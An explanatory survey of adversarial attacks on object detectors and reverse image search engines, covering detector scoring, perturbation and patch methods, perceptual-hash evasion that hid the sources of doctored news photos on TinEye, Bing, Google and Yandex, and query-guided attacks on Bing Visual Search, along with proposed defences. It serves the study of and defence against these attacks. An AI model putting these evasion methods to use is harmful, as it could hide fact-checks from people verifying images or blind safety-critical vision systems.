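# Deceptive inputs against visual search engines and object detectors: known weaknesses and how they are tested

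## How object detectors and visual search engines work, and what a deceptive input is

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image and names them. Given a photograph of a street, it produces a list of rectangles with labels such as "car," "person" and "stop sign." Detectors run in driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras. A visual search engine takes an image and returns the images in a collection that most resemble it. People use these engines to trace the origin of a photograph or find a product that looks like the one in a snapshot.

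Object detectors and visual search engines can fail by accident, as in fog or on a blurred picture, or because someone set out to make them fail. A deceptive input, which researchers mostly call an adversarial example, is an image, object or printed pattern that someone has crafted to make a vision system give a wrong output. Some look odd to anyone who sees them, while others differ from an ordinary photograph too little for people to notice. Readers can judge a claim that such an input "works" only if they know what the system computes and what the experimenters counted as a success.

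### From pixels to labelled boxes

A colour image reaches the detector as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose parameters engineers have tuned on labelled examples, turns that grid into candidate boxes. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) describe each box as having four numbers for its corners, an objectness score between 0 and 1 for whether anything is there, and a probability for each class of object. The confidence score is the objectness multiplied by the highest class probability, so a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a 0.8 probability of "stop sign" has a confidence of 0.72. Zouzou and colleagues caution that this score often over- or understates the real uncertainty and carries no statistical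 guarantee, even though it looks like the chance of being right.

A detector can produce thousands of candidate boxes for one image, many of them on the same object, and sorting them out requires a measure of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. A detection usually counts as correctly placed if its IoU with the box a human annotator drew is above 0.5. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset horizontally by 3 pixels, they share 70 pixels and together cover 130, so the IoU is 0.54 and the detection passes. With an offset of 4 pixels, they share 60 and cover 140, so the IoU is 0.43 and the detection fails. The same 4-pixel offset matters much less for larger boxes, and two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels would still have an IoU of 0.92.

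Non-maximum suppression uses this measure to delete duplicates. For a given class, it keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a fixed IoU. It then repeats this with the most confident remaining box until it has checked them all. A final filter removes boxes below a confidence threshold chosen by the system's designers. An attacker who wants to hide the stop sign only has to push its score below that threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a fall from 0.72 to 0.49 removes the sign from the output.

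### How the designs differ

In a two-stage detector, the first stage finds regions that might hold an object of any kind, and the second identifies what each region contains. The best-known example is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). Its first stage places nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at each position of a coarse grid and scores each box for objectness. A 1000 by 600 pixel image produces about 20,000 boxes. Non-maximum suppression at an IoU of 0.7 cuts the proposals to about 2,000, and in most tests no more than the top 300 went on to the second stage. The second stage labels only these regions and adjusts their edges, so it cannot detect an object that the first stage missed.

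One-stage detectors skip the search for regions. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) divided the image into a 7-by-7 grid and used a single pass to predict two boxes and one set of class probabilities for each cell, 98 boxes in all. Each object is detected by the cell that contains its centre. The detector processed 45 images a second, against 5 for the larger version of Faster R-CNN, though on a different graphics card. It was less accurate on small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, because each cell can be assigned only one class. The method's initials, YOLO, now refer to a long family of detectors. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry; they work for the company that develops several of its versions.

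*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) brought transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to object detection. Transformers are built around attention, a calculation in which every element of the input can draw on every other. The paper's detector, DETR, outputs a fixed number of predictions, far more than the number of objects in a typical image. During training, a matching procedure pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, and every unpaired prediction should be "no object". A second box on the same car therefore counts as an error. The network learns not to produce duplicates, so DETR does not need non-maximum suppression. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with about seven labelled objects each, DETR matched a well-tuned Faster R-CNN overall, but did better on large objects and worse on small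 ones.

The categories of detector have since become less distinct. Surveys of attacks often class DETR as a one-stage detector because it also works in a single pass. Jocher and colleagues describe YOLO26 as having two output branches. The default branch gives at most 300 boxes and needs no non-maximum suppression, while an optional one keeps that step and is typically slightly more accurate. These details affect how far results for one detector apply to another. An attack that disrupts non-maximum suppression, for instance by flooding a detector with false boxes, cannot work that way on a detector without that step. Much of the evidence also concerns old designs. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found that attack studies most often use Faster R-CNN, from 2015, and YOLOv3, from 2018.

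### How researchers keep score

Researchers usually report detector accuracy as one number, mean average precision (mAP), which is based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. A box is right if its label matches and its IoU with a real object passes the threshold. Raising recall tends to lower precision, because a detector that outputs more boxes finds more objects but also makes more mistakes.

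Suppose a test set contains four stop signs and a detector returns five stop-sign boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first, second and fourth boxes are correct and the other two are wrong. After two boxes, precision is 100% and recall is 50%. After four boxes, both are 75%. The detector never finds the remaining sign. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is about 0.69 here with the usual smoothing, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes.

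The IoU threshold changes the result, so careful authors state it. The label mAP@50 means a threshold of 0.5, while mAP@50:95 means the average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The second measure is much stricter and is the usual one on COCO, where the YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100, depending on size, and the largest detector in *GTR* (2026) reaches 59.4. Ren and colleagues reported 73.2 for Faster R-CNN in 2015, but on an easier test, PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes and counts an IoU of 0.5 as a hit.

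Many studies measure an attack by how far mAP falls, but mAP can miss attacks that lower confidence scores. Average precision uses those scores only to rank the boxes, so an attack that halved every score would leave mAP unchanged, provided the evaluator kept the low-scoring boxes. In a product that discards boxes below a fixed confidence threshold, the same attack could make many objects go undetected.

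Attack success rate, the other common measure, is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It is harder to compare across studies than mAP because each team defines success for itself. In the examples Winter and colleagues give, an attack named EBAD succeeds on an image when the chosen object carries the attacker's label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. For another attack, ASC, the evaluators used an IoU of 0.5 and added a confidence threshold that varied with the detector. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, cite a study of vanishing objects in which an attack succeeds only if it suppresses every box in the image. An attack that hides three of the four people in each photograph from the detector scores 0% under that rule, but 75% if the experimenters count people. Neither mAP nor attack success rate measures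 system-level success, which depends on what the whole product does with the detector's output.

### Visual search in two steps

A visual search engine first converts the query image into a compact form that a computer can compare quickly. This may be a perceptual hash, which is a short code that is similar for images that look alike, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar images get nearby lists. The operator has already converted every image in the collection in the same way. The engine then compares the query's code or list with the stored ones and returns the images with the closest matches.

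The "nearest" embedding can be the one with the smallest straight-line distance, or Euclidean distance, from the query. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses this measure. If embeddings had only two numbers, a query at (1, 1) would be about 1.4 away from an image at (2, 2) and 5 away from one at (4, 5), so the image at (2, 2) would come first in the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the distance is calculated the same way.

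Unlike an object detector, a visual search engine produces only a ranking, with no label to flip and no threshold that a match must clear. Moving the best match from first place to second achieves little, so Li and colleagues tried to disrupt the whole list, making the images most like the query fall and unrelated ones rise. They measured the damage partly by the share of relevant images among the first ten results and partly by mAP. In retrieval, mAP is averaged over queries instead of object classes and involves no boxes or IoU thresholds, so it is not comparable with the mAP used for detectors.

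### The formal definition

In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the change to an image that most increases the model's error, within a limit. Winter and colleagues state it in a form that most of the field shares:

maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, written as a list of its pixel values, and y is the correct answer, which for a detector means the true boxes and labels. The model's parameters are θ (theta). L is the loss, a number that is small when the model's output is close to y and large when it is far off. Training adjusts θ to keep the loss small over many images. The attacker leaves θ unchanged and adds δ (delta), a list of changes to the pixel values, to the image. The deceptive input is x + δ.

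The limit is ε (epsilon), and the bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8, a value of 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108, and every pixel in the image can change by that much at once. Smaller changes can be enough to deceive an image classifier, a network that gives one label to a whole image. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that a classifier recognised with 98% confidence. After changes of at most 4 on the 255-point scale, which people cannot see, the classifier chose a wrong category.

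Other limits cap the number of pixels that may change or the overall size of the change. For a patch, the attacker may change the pixels inside a small area by any amount but can't change the rest. ε may not mean the same thing in two papers. Winter and colleagues found one attack in which ε limits the change in the finished image, another in which it limits only the change at each step of the calculation, and a third in which a setting of 5 produced changes of 7. They also doubt that the largest change to a single pixel is a good guide to what people notice.

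A neural network is a chain of differentiable calculations, so an attacker who has θ can work out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss. To find δ, the attacker changes all the pixels slightly in the harmful direction, recalculates, and repeats. This search is not guaranteed to find the worst possible δ, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

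The resulting pattern looks like noise, but random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) added such perturbations to the test images of a Faster R-CNN detector, and its mean average precision (mAP) dropped from 69.1 to 5.9. When they randomly shuffled the perturbations before adding them, mAP was 68.7.

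Two variations on the formula cover most of the remaining cases. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer maximises the loss for the true answer minus the loss for the wanted one. Where no correct label exists, as in image search, the attacker can maximise the distance between the model's outputs before and after the change. Guo and colleagues use this broader form as their general definition. A search engine's output is the embedding, so the attack moves the query away from the images it would normally be closest to.

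By 2014 researchers had shown that faint perturbations fool image classifiers. Detectors looked harder to fool, because a classifier makes one decision per image while a detector makes one for every candidate box, and the number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels. Xie and colleagues published one of the first attacks on detectors in March 2017. They found that perturbing an image produced new candidate boxes, which the network could still label correctly. They therefore attacked about 3,000 candidates per image instead of 300, so that any new box would lie close to one they had already attacked. In December 2018 Li and colleagues published what they described as the first attack on image retrieval. They computed a single perturbation to add to any image, and it cut retrieval scores by at least half on two standard collections of photographs of Oxford and Paris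 buildings.

### What distinguishes one attack from another

Deceptive inputs differ partly in what the attacker changes and where. A perturbation is a small change spread over the whole image and meant to go unnoticed. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one area. In a digital attack, the attacker alters the image file before it reaches the model, and so needs access to the file. Someone who uploads a query to a search engine has that access, but it is hard to get for someone who wants to fool the camera in a stranger's car. In a physical attack, the attacker places something in the scene for the camera to capture. Patches suit physical attacks because an attacker can print them, but cannot apply a faint change of colour to an entire street.

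Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, including its design and parameters, and can calculate δ directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model and can use either a query-based or a transfer attack. In a query-based attack, the attacker repeatedly submits images to the target and adjusts them according to how its output changes. This can take a great many queries, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that each one adds to the risk of discovery. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the input on one or more surrogate models that they can inspect, and hopes that it also fools the target. Xie and colleagues found that their perturbations transferred best between networks of the same architecture. Many studies also describe grey-box attacks, where the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, perhaps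 the architecture but not the parameters.

Query-based attacks are harder against search engines. A detector may return confidence scores, which respond to small changes in the image and so help the attacker tell which changes are working. A ranking either changes abruptly or stays the same. To get around this, Li and colleagues trained a surrogate to reproduce the target's rankings and then attacked the surrogate, but they assumed that they knew the target's architecture, which an outsider often would not. A white-box success rate is best read as an estimate of the worst case. It shows that the model has a weakness, but not whether anyone without the model's files could exploit it.

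Attacks also differ in their goal. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, usually by lowering the object's objectness or class score until the detector discards its box. An appearing attack raises those scores where there is no object, so the detector reports one. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place but changes its class, so that a stop sign is labelled as another sign. Some attacks count any error as success, and a few only shift the boxes. Roughly equivalent attacks on visual search push true matches out of the results or move an irrelevant image near the top.

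### Why physical patches take more work

A patch in a computer file reaches the model with every pixel value as the attacker set it. A printed patch on a wall reaches it altered, because the printer cannot reproduce every colour, sunlight and shade change the ones it can, and the camera captures the pattern from an angle and at a distance, perhaps with a little blur. A patch that spans 100 pixels at five metres spans 50 at ten, so an effect that depends on fine detail may be lost at the longer distance.

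The standard remedy goes by the name Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of one image, the attacker works with a large family of simulated views. At each step the computer draws random conditions, such as a viewing angle or a level of light, applies them to the image with the patch in it, and calculates the loss for that view. It then changes the patch so that the average loss over many such draws goes up. In symbols, with t for one set of simulated conditions and T for the range they come from:

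maximise the average of L(t(x + δ), θ, y) over conditions t from T

A patch that has to work from different angles and in different light will generally be less effective in any one view than a patch made for that view alone, but it is more likely to still work in the next frame of a video. Nguyen and colleagues describe two further terms that attackers add to the calculation. One penalises colours that a printer can't produce. The other penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because a camera may not capture such fine noise well.

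A physical result therefore depends on the range T. If the simulation covered angles up to 20 degrees, success there is no evidence of success at 45. The simulated views may also differ from what a real camera records in ways nobody anticipated. Real-world tests are expensive, so researchers often rely on simulation, even though its accuracy is not always clear. Nguyen and colleagues mention a study of stickers on road signs that varied position, orientation and lighting with some care but did not check the simulated images against real ones.

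## Reverse image search engines that match image fingerprints

Someone who doubts a photograph in the news can upload it to a reverse image search engine to look for earlier copies. If the original turns up, comparing the two exposes any editing. In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) tried to stop four engines (TinEye, Microsoft Bing, Google and Yandex) from finding the original. In one of their examples, a forger had added the word "Communist" to a campaign sign in a photograph of the activist Linda Sarsour with Stacey Abrams, then a candidate for governor of Georgia. The fake spread widely online. Although the forger had also cropped and resized it, a Google search still led to the original. After Hao and colleagues made small changes to the fake's pixels, the original no longer appeared in Google's top results.

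This attack deceives the person who searches. The attacker only has to publish the altered picture and wait for others to upload it to the search engine. The attack is purely digital, so it avoids the difficulties of printed patches.

### How a perceptual hash finds a copy

An ordinary cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it can find only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes, compresses or slightly recolours an image. Hao and colleagues worked mainly with pHash, a perceptual hash that security researchers often use.

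The program first transforms the image by shrinking it to 32 by 32 grey pixels and rewriting it as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then extracts features by keeping the strengths of the 64 broadest patterns, which capture the main layout of light and dark. Finally, it quantises these strengths into a 64-bit code, where each bit records whether one strength is above or below the median of the 64.

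The engine compares two codes by their normalised Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ divided by the length of the code. If 20 of 64 bits differ, the distance is 0.3125. In most studies that use perceptual hashes, two images match if their distance is below a threshold between 0.1 and 0.4. The pair in this example would match under a threshold of 0.4 but not under one of 0.2, which allows only 12 differing bits.

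Raising the match threshold catches more altered copies but also returns more unrelated images. When Hao and colleagues searched a collection of about 1.28 million images with pHash, most queries returned no more than one wrong result at a threshold of 0.15, but the typical query returned about 100,000 near 0.47. An operator therefore can't defeat the attack just by raising the threshold.

The weakness lies partly in the last step. If the strength of a wave pattern is just above the median, a tiny change to the image can push it below and flip its bit. An attacker who flips enough bits can make the code very different from the original while the picture looks much the same.

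### Keeping the look and changing the hash

The attack has two aims, which Hao and colleagues combined in one formula. With o for the original image and a for the attack image, the attacker looks for the image a that does the following:

minimise D(a, o) + c · f(a, o)

D is the visual difference between the two images. Hao and colleagues measured it mainly with LPIPS, a neural network score that approximates how different two pictures look to people. The term f is large while the hashes are similar, and c sets its weight relative to D. The formula for f is max(tanh(1 − h/d), 0), where h is the current distance between the hashes and d is the distance the attacker wants. With a target of 20 bits out of 64, f is 0.76 when the hashes are identical, 0.46 when 10 bits differ and 0 once 20 bits differ, which leaves only the visual difference to reduce.

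An attacker would normally use the gradient to find which pixels to change, but a hash has no useful gradient because its bits stay the same and then suddenly flip. Hao and colleagues, who also assumed black-box access to the hash, estimated the gradient from outputs alone. Their program shifts the image very slightly in one direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the formula's results at the two points to find which direction lowers the value.

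A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 pixel values, so repeating this for each one would be slow. Hao and colleagues instead computed the changes on a coarser grid and enlarged them, and began with a greyscale copy of the image. The greyscale start alone cut the average number of rounds from 199 to about 25. An attacker can accept this much computation, and a slow measure like LPIPS, because they care about only a few images, while a search engine has to compare every query with billions.

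### Results in the laboratory

For the controlled tests, Hao and colleagues built their own search engine over the same 1.28 million images, with a pHash threshold of 0.2. They attacked 100 of the images, half from ImageNet, a large research collection of everyday photographs, and half portraits. When the attack aimed for 10 differing bits, the original stayed among the first five results for 96% of the ImageNet pictures and all of the portraits. At 20 bits, the engine failed to return the original for all of the ImageNet pictures and 94% of the portraits. These results follow almost directly from the threshold, which allows at most 12 differing bits. The experiment also showed that the attack could reach 20 bits with little visible change. The average LPIPS score was 0.05 or less, and Hao and colleagues consider two images still visually similar at about 0.1.

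The attack also worked against Blockhash, which divides the image into 256 blocks and derives one bit from the colour values of each. Blockhash is meant to be more robust than pHash, and the attack had to change the images more, but it still removed the original from the search results in every case.

In these tests the attacker could query the same hash that the engine used. A public search engine doesn't reveal its hash codes, so the attacker can only use a transfer attack, crafting images against a local hash in the hope that they also fool the engine's. Hao and colleagues tested this by crafting images against pHash and searching for them with four other hashes. The basic attack hid the original in 32–66% of searches, depending on the hash. Stretching the picture slightly and cropping it back to size before computing the pixel changes raised this range to 72–84%, but also made the pictures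 look more different from the originals.

### Results on four live engines

Huang, Liang and Gong (2018) had attacked Google's image search earlier, in *Fooling Image Search Engine*, presented at the DEF CON China Beta security conference in May 2018. They targeted an image's keypoints, the distinctive spots that some engines use to match pictures. They removed keypoints or added false ones, sometimes by surrounding the picture with a frame full of them. They report in the abstract that they evaded Google's search while keeping the image usable, but they give no success rate there.

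Hao and colleagues tried to measure that using portraits of models, which appear on many websites because advertisers use them. For a sample of 50 portraits, Google returned an average of 108.5 entries each. The researchers made the attack images on their own computers and submitted them to the four engines. They checked the first 50 entries for each query by hand, because the attacks targeted automatic measures of similarity. An attack counted as a success if no true match appeared in the first ten results, about what a user sees on the first page.

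Hao and colleagues first tried six versions of the attack on five pictures, and the results varied by search engine. Bing found no true match for any of the 30 attack images. On TinEye, the best versions hid the original for two of the five pictures. On Google, only one attack image kept the original off the first page. They then strengthened the best version, with a larger target distance and more stretching, and tested it on 50 randomly chosen portraits. The study's best-known figures come from this second round, which involved 2,578 entries.

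| Engine | True match in first ten, before → after | False results, before → after | Change in number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% → 0% | 0% → 100% | −100% |
| Bing | 34% → 0% | 66% → 100% | −100% |
| Google | 96% → 36% | 11% → 66% | −88% |
| Yandex | 86% → 58% | 21% → 90% | +1,364% |

The TinEye result is the clearest because the engine found all 50 untouched portraits and none of the attacked ones. Hao and colleagues also report 100% success on Bing, but Bing had found only 17 of the 50 portraits before the attack, and the figure counts the other 33 as successes.

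The 64% success rate on Google includes two pictures that Google had missed from the start. With only 50 pictures, the true rate for portraits of this kind could plausibly be between about 50% and 76%. On Yandex, the number of results rose nearly fifteenfold on average, and nine in ten were wrong. But the first page still included a true match for 29 of the 50 pictures, so a patient user would usually have found the source.

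The false-result figures for TinEye and Bing probably count an empty results page as 100% false. Bing's 34% and 66% before the attack add up to exactly 100%, and after the attack both engines returned practically nothing, yet their results were counted as entirely false. If so, users of these two engines would have seen few or no results and could easily have thought that the picture was new. TinEye tells users in its guide that no results means the image "doesn't exist in the TinEye index." That conclusion would have been wrong for all 50 attack images.

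The live tests also do not show how much of the effect came from the pixel changes, because their tables compare the attack images with untouched originals, not with images that were only stretched and cropped. In the TinEye trial, the version crafted using pHash hid two of five originals with stretching and none without it. Stretching alone barely changed the hash in the laboratory, but TinEye may not use pHash, and the main test used more stretching than the laboratory did.

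Hao and colleagues' last example was a video still from the 2020 US presidential election. A tweet presented it as proof that an election worker in Pennsylvania was filling in ballots. The worker was copying out damaged ballots that the counting machines could not read, and someone had cropped out the observers from both parties. A search for the cropped picture gave 160 matches on Google and 4 on TinEye, and both lists included a newspaper report that explained the scene. A first attack image cut these numbers to 11 and 0, and a stronger one cut both to 0. This is only one example, but it shows that such an attack can hide reports correcting a false claim as well as the original picture.

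### Why the engines responded differently

Hao and colleagues examined the attacks that failed, most of them on Google, but found no clear pattern and could not establish the cause. Pictures with many copies online were no easier or harder to hide than rare ones, and attacks that left more visible noise did not succeed more often.

TinEye says it computes a compact fingerprint for each query and compares it with every image in its index. It looks for copies, including cropped or edited ones, and does not usually return different pictures of the same subject. If an altered image's fingerprint is too far from the original's, TinEye has nothing else to return, which fits the empty results. Yandex says it added neural networks to its image search in 2014 to find pictures with related content. Such a system can always return something that resembles the query, which for a portrait may well be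 other people's faces. This would explain the many false matches, although nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

Hao and colleagues describe perceptual hashing as heavily used in all four engines, but Microsoft's engineers had already described Bing differently in *Web-Scale Responsive Visual Search at Bing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2018). Their system narrows tens of billions of images to a few million with a coarse index, then to thousands with one neural-network feature. It ranks those with many features together, among which neural-network features matter most. Separate features detect duplicates, mainly so that Bing can remove them from the results. The collapse on Bing is therefore weak evidence about perceptual hashes. The engine may have used a strict test for copies when listing pages with the same image, or the attack may have disturbed other features as well.

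Huang and colleagues evaded Google's reverse image search by altering keypoints, and Hao and colleagues did so by altering a hash. Neither result proves that Google used the altered feature, because an attack designed against one feature can also work on a system that uses another.

### Countermeasures

The obvious defence is to use several hashes at once, so that one catches an image that escapes another. Hao and colleagues tested this with five hashes, whose results the server merged into one list. In their adaptive attack, the attacker knew all five hashes and optimised the image against them together. The original disappeared from the results every time, and the images changed only slightly more than in attacks on a single hash. They also suggest a robust search mode that users could switch on when investigating a suspicious picture. It would accept looser matches, and these users would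 tolerate more wrong results to find the source.

Their other proposal, a browser extension, needs no cooperation from the search engine. It would make several randomly altered copies of the picture, search for all of them and combine the results. They hope that rotating, stretching or filtering the image will destroy the attacker's careful changes. Hao and colleagues tested a simple version on Google with eight copies of each of the 50 attack images. A true match appeared in the first ten results for 76% of the attack images, up from 36%, and the share of false results fell from 66% to 39%. This recovers two thirds of the loss caused by the attack, but requires eight searches instead of one.

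But the attack images in that test were made without considering the defence. Hao and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot prepare for random alterations, since they differ for every user. Yet makers of printed patches prepare for random alterations by using Expectation Over Transformation. Until someone tries this method against the extension, the 76% is best read as a result against attackers who haven't prepared for the defence.

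### The engines since 2021

TinEye still describes its method as fingerprint matching, while Google has changed the most. According to *A Black Box Comparison of Machine Learning Reverse Image Search* (2023), Google built Lens, its visual search tool, into Chrome's reverse image search in 2022. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Image Search Now Uses Google Lens* reports the same switch for photographs uploaded to Google Images. Google says Lens compares the objects in a picture with other images and may also use words and other data from the pages where those images appear. McHugh-Johnson (2026) writes in *Ask a Techspert* that in Google's AI Mode, a Gemini model examines the picture and then decides which searches to run through Lens.

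Less information is available about Bing and Yandex. Bing still lists pages that use a given image, but Microsoft's help page does not explain how it finds them. Yandex introduced a model in 2024 that handles text and images together. Engines can also change quickly without announcement. *A Black Box Comparison of Machine Learning Reverse Image Search* tested search engines on 24 ordinary pictures in July 2022 and again in October, and found that both Google and Bing had improved markedly.

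Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the four-engine test since 2021, so it is unknown how these engines would handle such images today. Google's move to Lens may have made attacks on hashes less effective there, but this is a guess. The nearest evidence comes from the reverse case, in which images crafted against neural networks are tested on hashes. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) crafted images against a group of neural networks and found that none of the images escaped PDQ, a 256-bit hash from Meta, or a 256-bit version of pHash.

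The hashes are still easy to evade when the attacker knows which one is in use. In the same benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues attacked 100 images with full knowledge of each hash, using smooth approximations to obtain gradients. Changes of at most 2 points on the 255-point scale were enough to evade pHash for 74% of the images and PDQ for 22%. Changes of up to 8 points evaded PDQ for 97%. The match threshold allowed only about one false match in ten million comparisons, and such a strict threshold makes evasion easier. Making an unrelated picture match a chosen one was much harder. Even with changes of up to 16 points, which noticeably degrade the picture, this attack worked on PDQ for only 6% of images.

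A search can also fail because the image is not in the index, as is the case for many frames from inside a video. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) tested whether Google Lens could find the source of misleading videos. For each video, the study submitted 16 frames and checked the first ten results for every frame. Lens found the source for 26% of the videos, although nobody had altered the frames to defeat the search.

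## Visual search engines that compare learned image features

Engines such as Bing rank pictures mainly by embeddings instead of hashes. Unlike a hash, whose bits flip, an embedding changes smoothly as the pixels change, so an attacker who has the network that computes it, or a similar network, can calculate which faint changes to the picture will alter the embedding most.

The attacks in this section alter the query image, not the collection being searched. Between 2018 and 2021, three research teams tried them on the live versions of Google Images, Bing and the shopping search of the Chinese retailer JD.com. Most of the evidence from live engines is therefore five to eight years old. The main newer test dates from 2025.

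### How a small shift reorders the results

Many engines scale all embeddings to the same length, so that only their direction matters. If embeddings had only two numbers, each picture's embedding could be drawn as a direction on a compass. Suppose the query points to 0 degrees, a red shoe in the catalogue to 10 degrees and a brown shoe to 25. The engine scores each item by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the query's. The cosine is 1 when the directions are identical. The red shoe scores 0.985 and the brown one 0.906, so the red shoe ranks first in the results.

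Now an attacker changes the query's pixels so that its embedding turns by 20 degrees, towards the shoes. The red shoe is still 10 degrees away, on the other side, and still scores 0.985. But the brown shoe is only 5 degrees away and scores 0.996, so it comes first. The order flips once the query passes 17.5 degrees, halfway between the two. (For embeddings of equal length, ranking by straight-line distance gives the same order.)

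Pushing both shoes out of the results takes a much larger change to the query than swapping two close neighbours. The query's feature vector has to turn until enough other pictures are closer to it than either shoe, and that can be a large turn in a catalogue with thousands of similar shoes. Some orders are impossible. If three items lie on a straight line, no query can be closer to both outer items than to the middle one, so the middle one never ranks last.

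Some teams that tested live engines tried to replace the whole list of results, while others tried only to rearrange it, so their percentages are not comparable.

### One perturbation for every photograph, tried on Google Images

Li and colleagues trained their universal perturbation, which is the same for every image, on 1,691 images and compared three methods. The simplest, adapted from attacks on classifiers, sorted the images into groups and pushed each image out of its own group. The second made distant images look closer to the query than near ones, and the third tried to reverse the whole ranking.

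The team compared the three methods by dropping rate, the fall in a retrieval score divided by the score before the attack. On their best retrieval model, for example, the perturbation cut mean average precision on the Oxford photographs from 86.2 to 31.7, a dropping rate of 63%. The classifier-style attack, which pushes a picture out of its group, averaged only 24% across all the test collections and scores for that model, so it evidently left much of the ranking in place. The second method averaged 67% and the third 68%.

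The perturbation transferred poorly between different kinds of network. The dropping rate was 35–68% between models that shared a network and differed only in how they condensed its output into an embedding, but 8–24% between models with different networks. This matters for a live test because Li and colleagues did not know which network Google used.

For that test, they searched Google Images with 100 of the Oxford and Paris photographs, before and after adding the perturbation to each. They had crafted the perturbation without using Google's results, so the searches served only to measure its effect. On average, 62.85% of the original results were missing from the new list. Google's suggested keywords also changed, in one case from "monochrome" to "tree."

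This absent rate is a crude measure. If a search for a tower returned entirely new photographs of the same tower, the rate would be 100%, although the user would notice nothing wrong. Li and colleagues could not calculate the fall in mean average precision, because nobody had labelled which of Google's billions of pictures were relevant. They also did not report how much the list changed after a harmless edit, such as adding random noise of the same strength. The test is at least seven years old and predates Google's move to Lens.

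### QAIR: using Bing's answers to guide the attack

Li, Li and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach in *QAIR* and used the engine's own answers to guide the attack. (Despite the shared surname, this is a different team, based mainly at Alibaba.) Their example was a company that protects graphic designs by searching its database for copies of each new submission. A plagiarist who perturbs a copied design could make that search return unrelated designs.

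The attacker in this scenario sees a ranked list of pictures, with no labels or similarity scores. The goal is that none of the first K results for the original image appears among the first K for the altered one. With R for the list of the first K results, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that satisfies:

R(x) ∩ R(x + δ) = ∅, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This condition is either met or not, so it gives the attacker no guidance. QAIR replaces it with a score that falls gradually as the original results disappear. Each place in the list has a weight, and each original result still in the list adds to the score the weight of its old place multiplied by the weight of its new one. For a list of four, the weights are 7/11, 3/11, 1/11 and 0. An unchanged list scores 0.49. If only the original top result remains, and it has dropped to third place, the score is 7/11 × 1/11, or about 0.06. In a long list,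 the first place has about half the total weight and the second a quarter, so the attack concentrates on the results that users are most likely to look at.

The attacker still has to choose which pixels to change, and random guesses waste queries, so QAIR guides the choice with a substitute model built from the engine's results. The attacker submits an arbitrary picture, picks ten results spaced evenly down the list and submits each of them. After two more rounds, the attacker has made 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries. Each list provides many comparisons. For example, it shows that the fifth result resembles the query more than the five-hundredth does. The attacker trains the substitute until its distances agree with these comparisons. This needs no data from the engine's owner, because the engine supplies both the pictures and their order. The same substitute can be reused for every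 image attacked later.

During the attack, the program uses the substitute to choose a direction in which to change the pixels, then tries a small step in that direction on the real engine. It continues in that direction if the overlap score falls and reverses if the score rises. An ordinary transfer attack has no such correction when the substitute is wrong.

Li and colleagues tested how much each part of the attack contributes, using 250 product photographs from eBay listings, with at most 200 queries per image and K set to 16. With random directions and a plain count of surviving results, the attack succeeded for 48% of the images. Using a ready-made network trained on ImageNet to suggest directions raised this to 81%, and using a substitute built from the engine's answers raised it to 84%. Weighting the results by their place in the ranking brought it to 90%, with 35 queries on average.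 Most of the gain came from using a network to suggest directions, and the ready-made one worked nearly as well as the substitute.

The attack was less successful on pictures of birds, working for 69% of the images. The test collection had only 100 species, with many pictures of each. Three earlier methods, designed for classifiers, succeeded for at most 4% of these images within the same limit on pixel changes, even with 10,000 queries per image.

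Li and colleagues attacked Bing Visual Search, the only engine they found that accepted automated queries, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The attack succeeded for 98% of the pictures, with 33 queries on average. They allowed pixel values to change by up to a tenth of their full range (about 25 points on the 255-point scale), twice the limit in their laboratory tests. They also raised K to 100, because Bing may hold thousands of pictures similar to the query.

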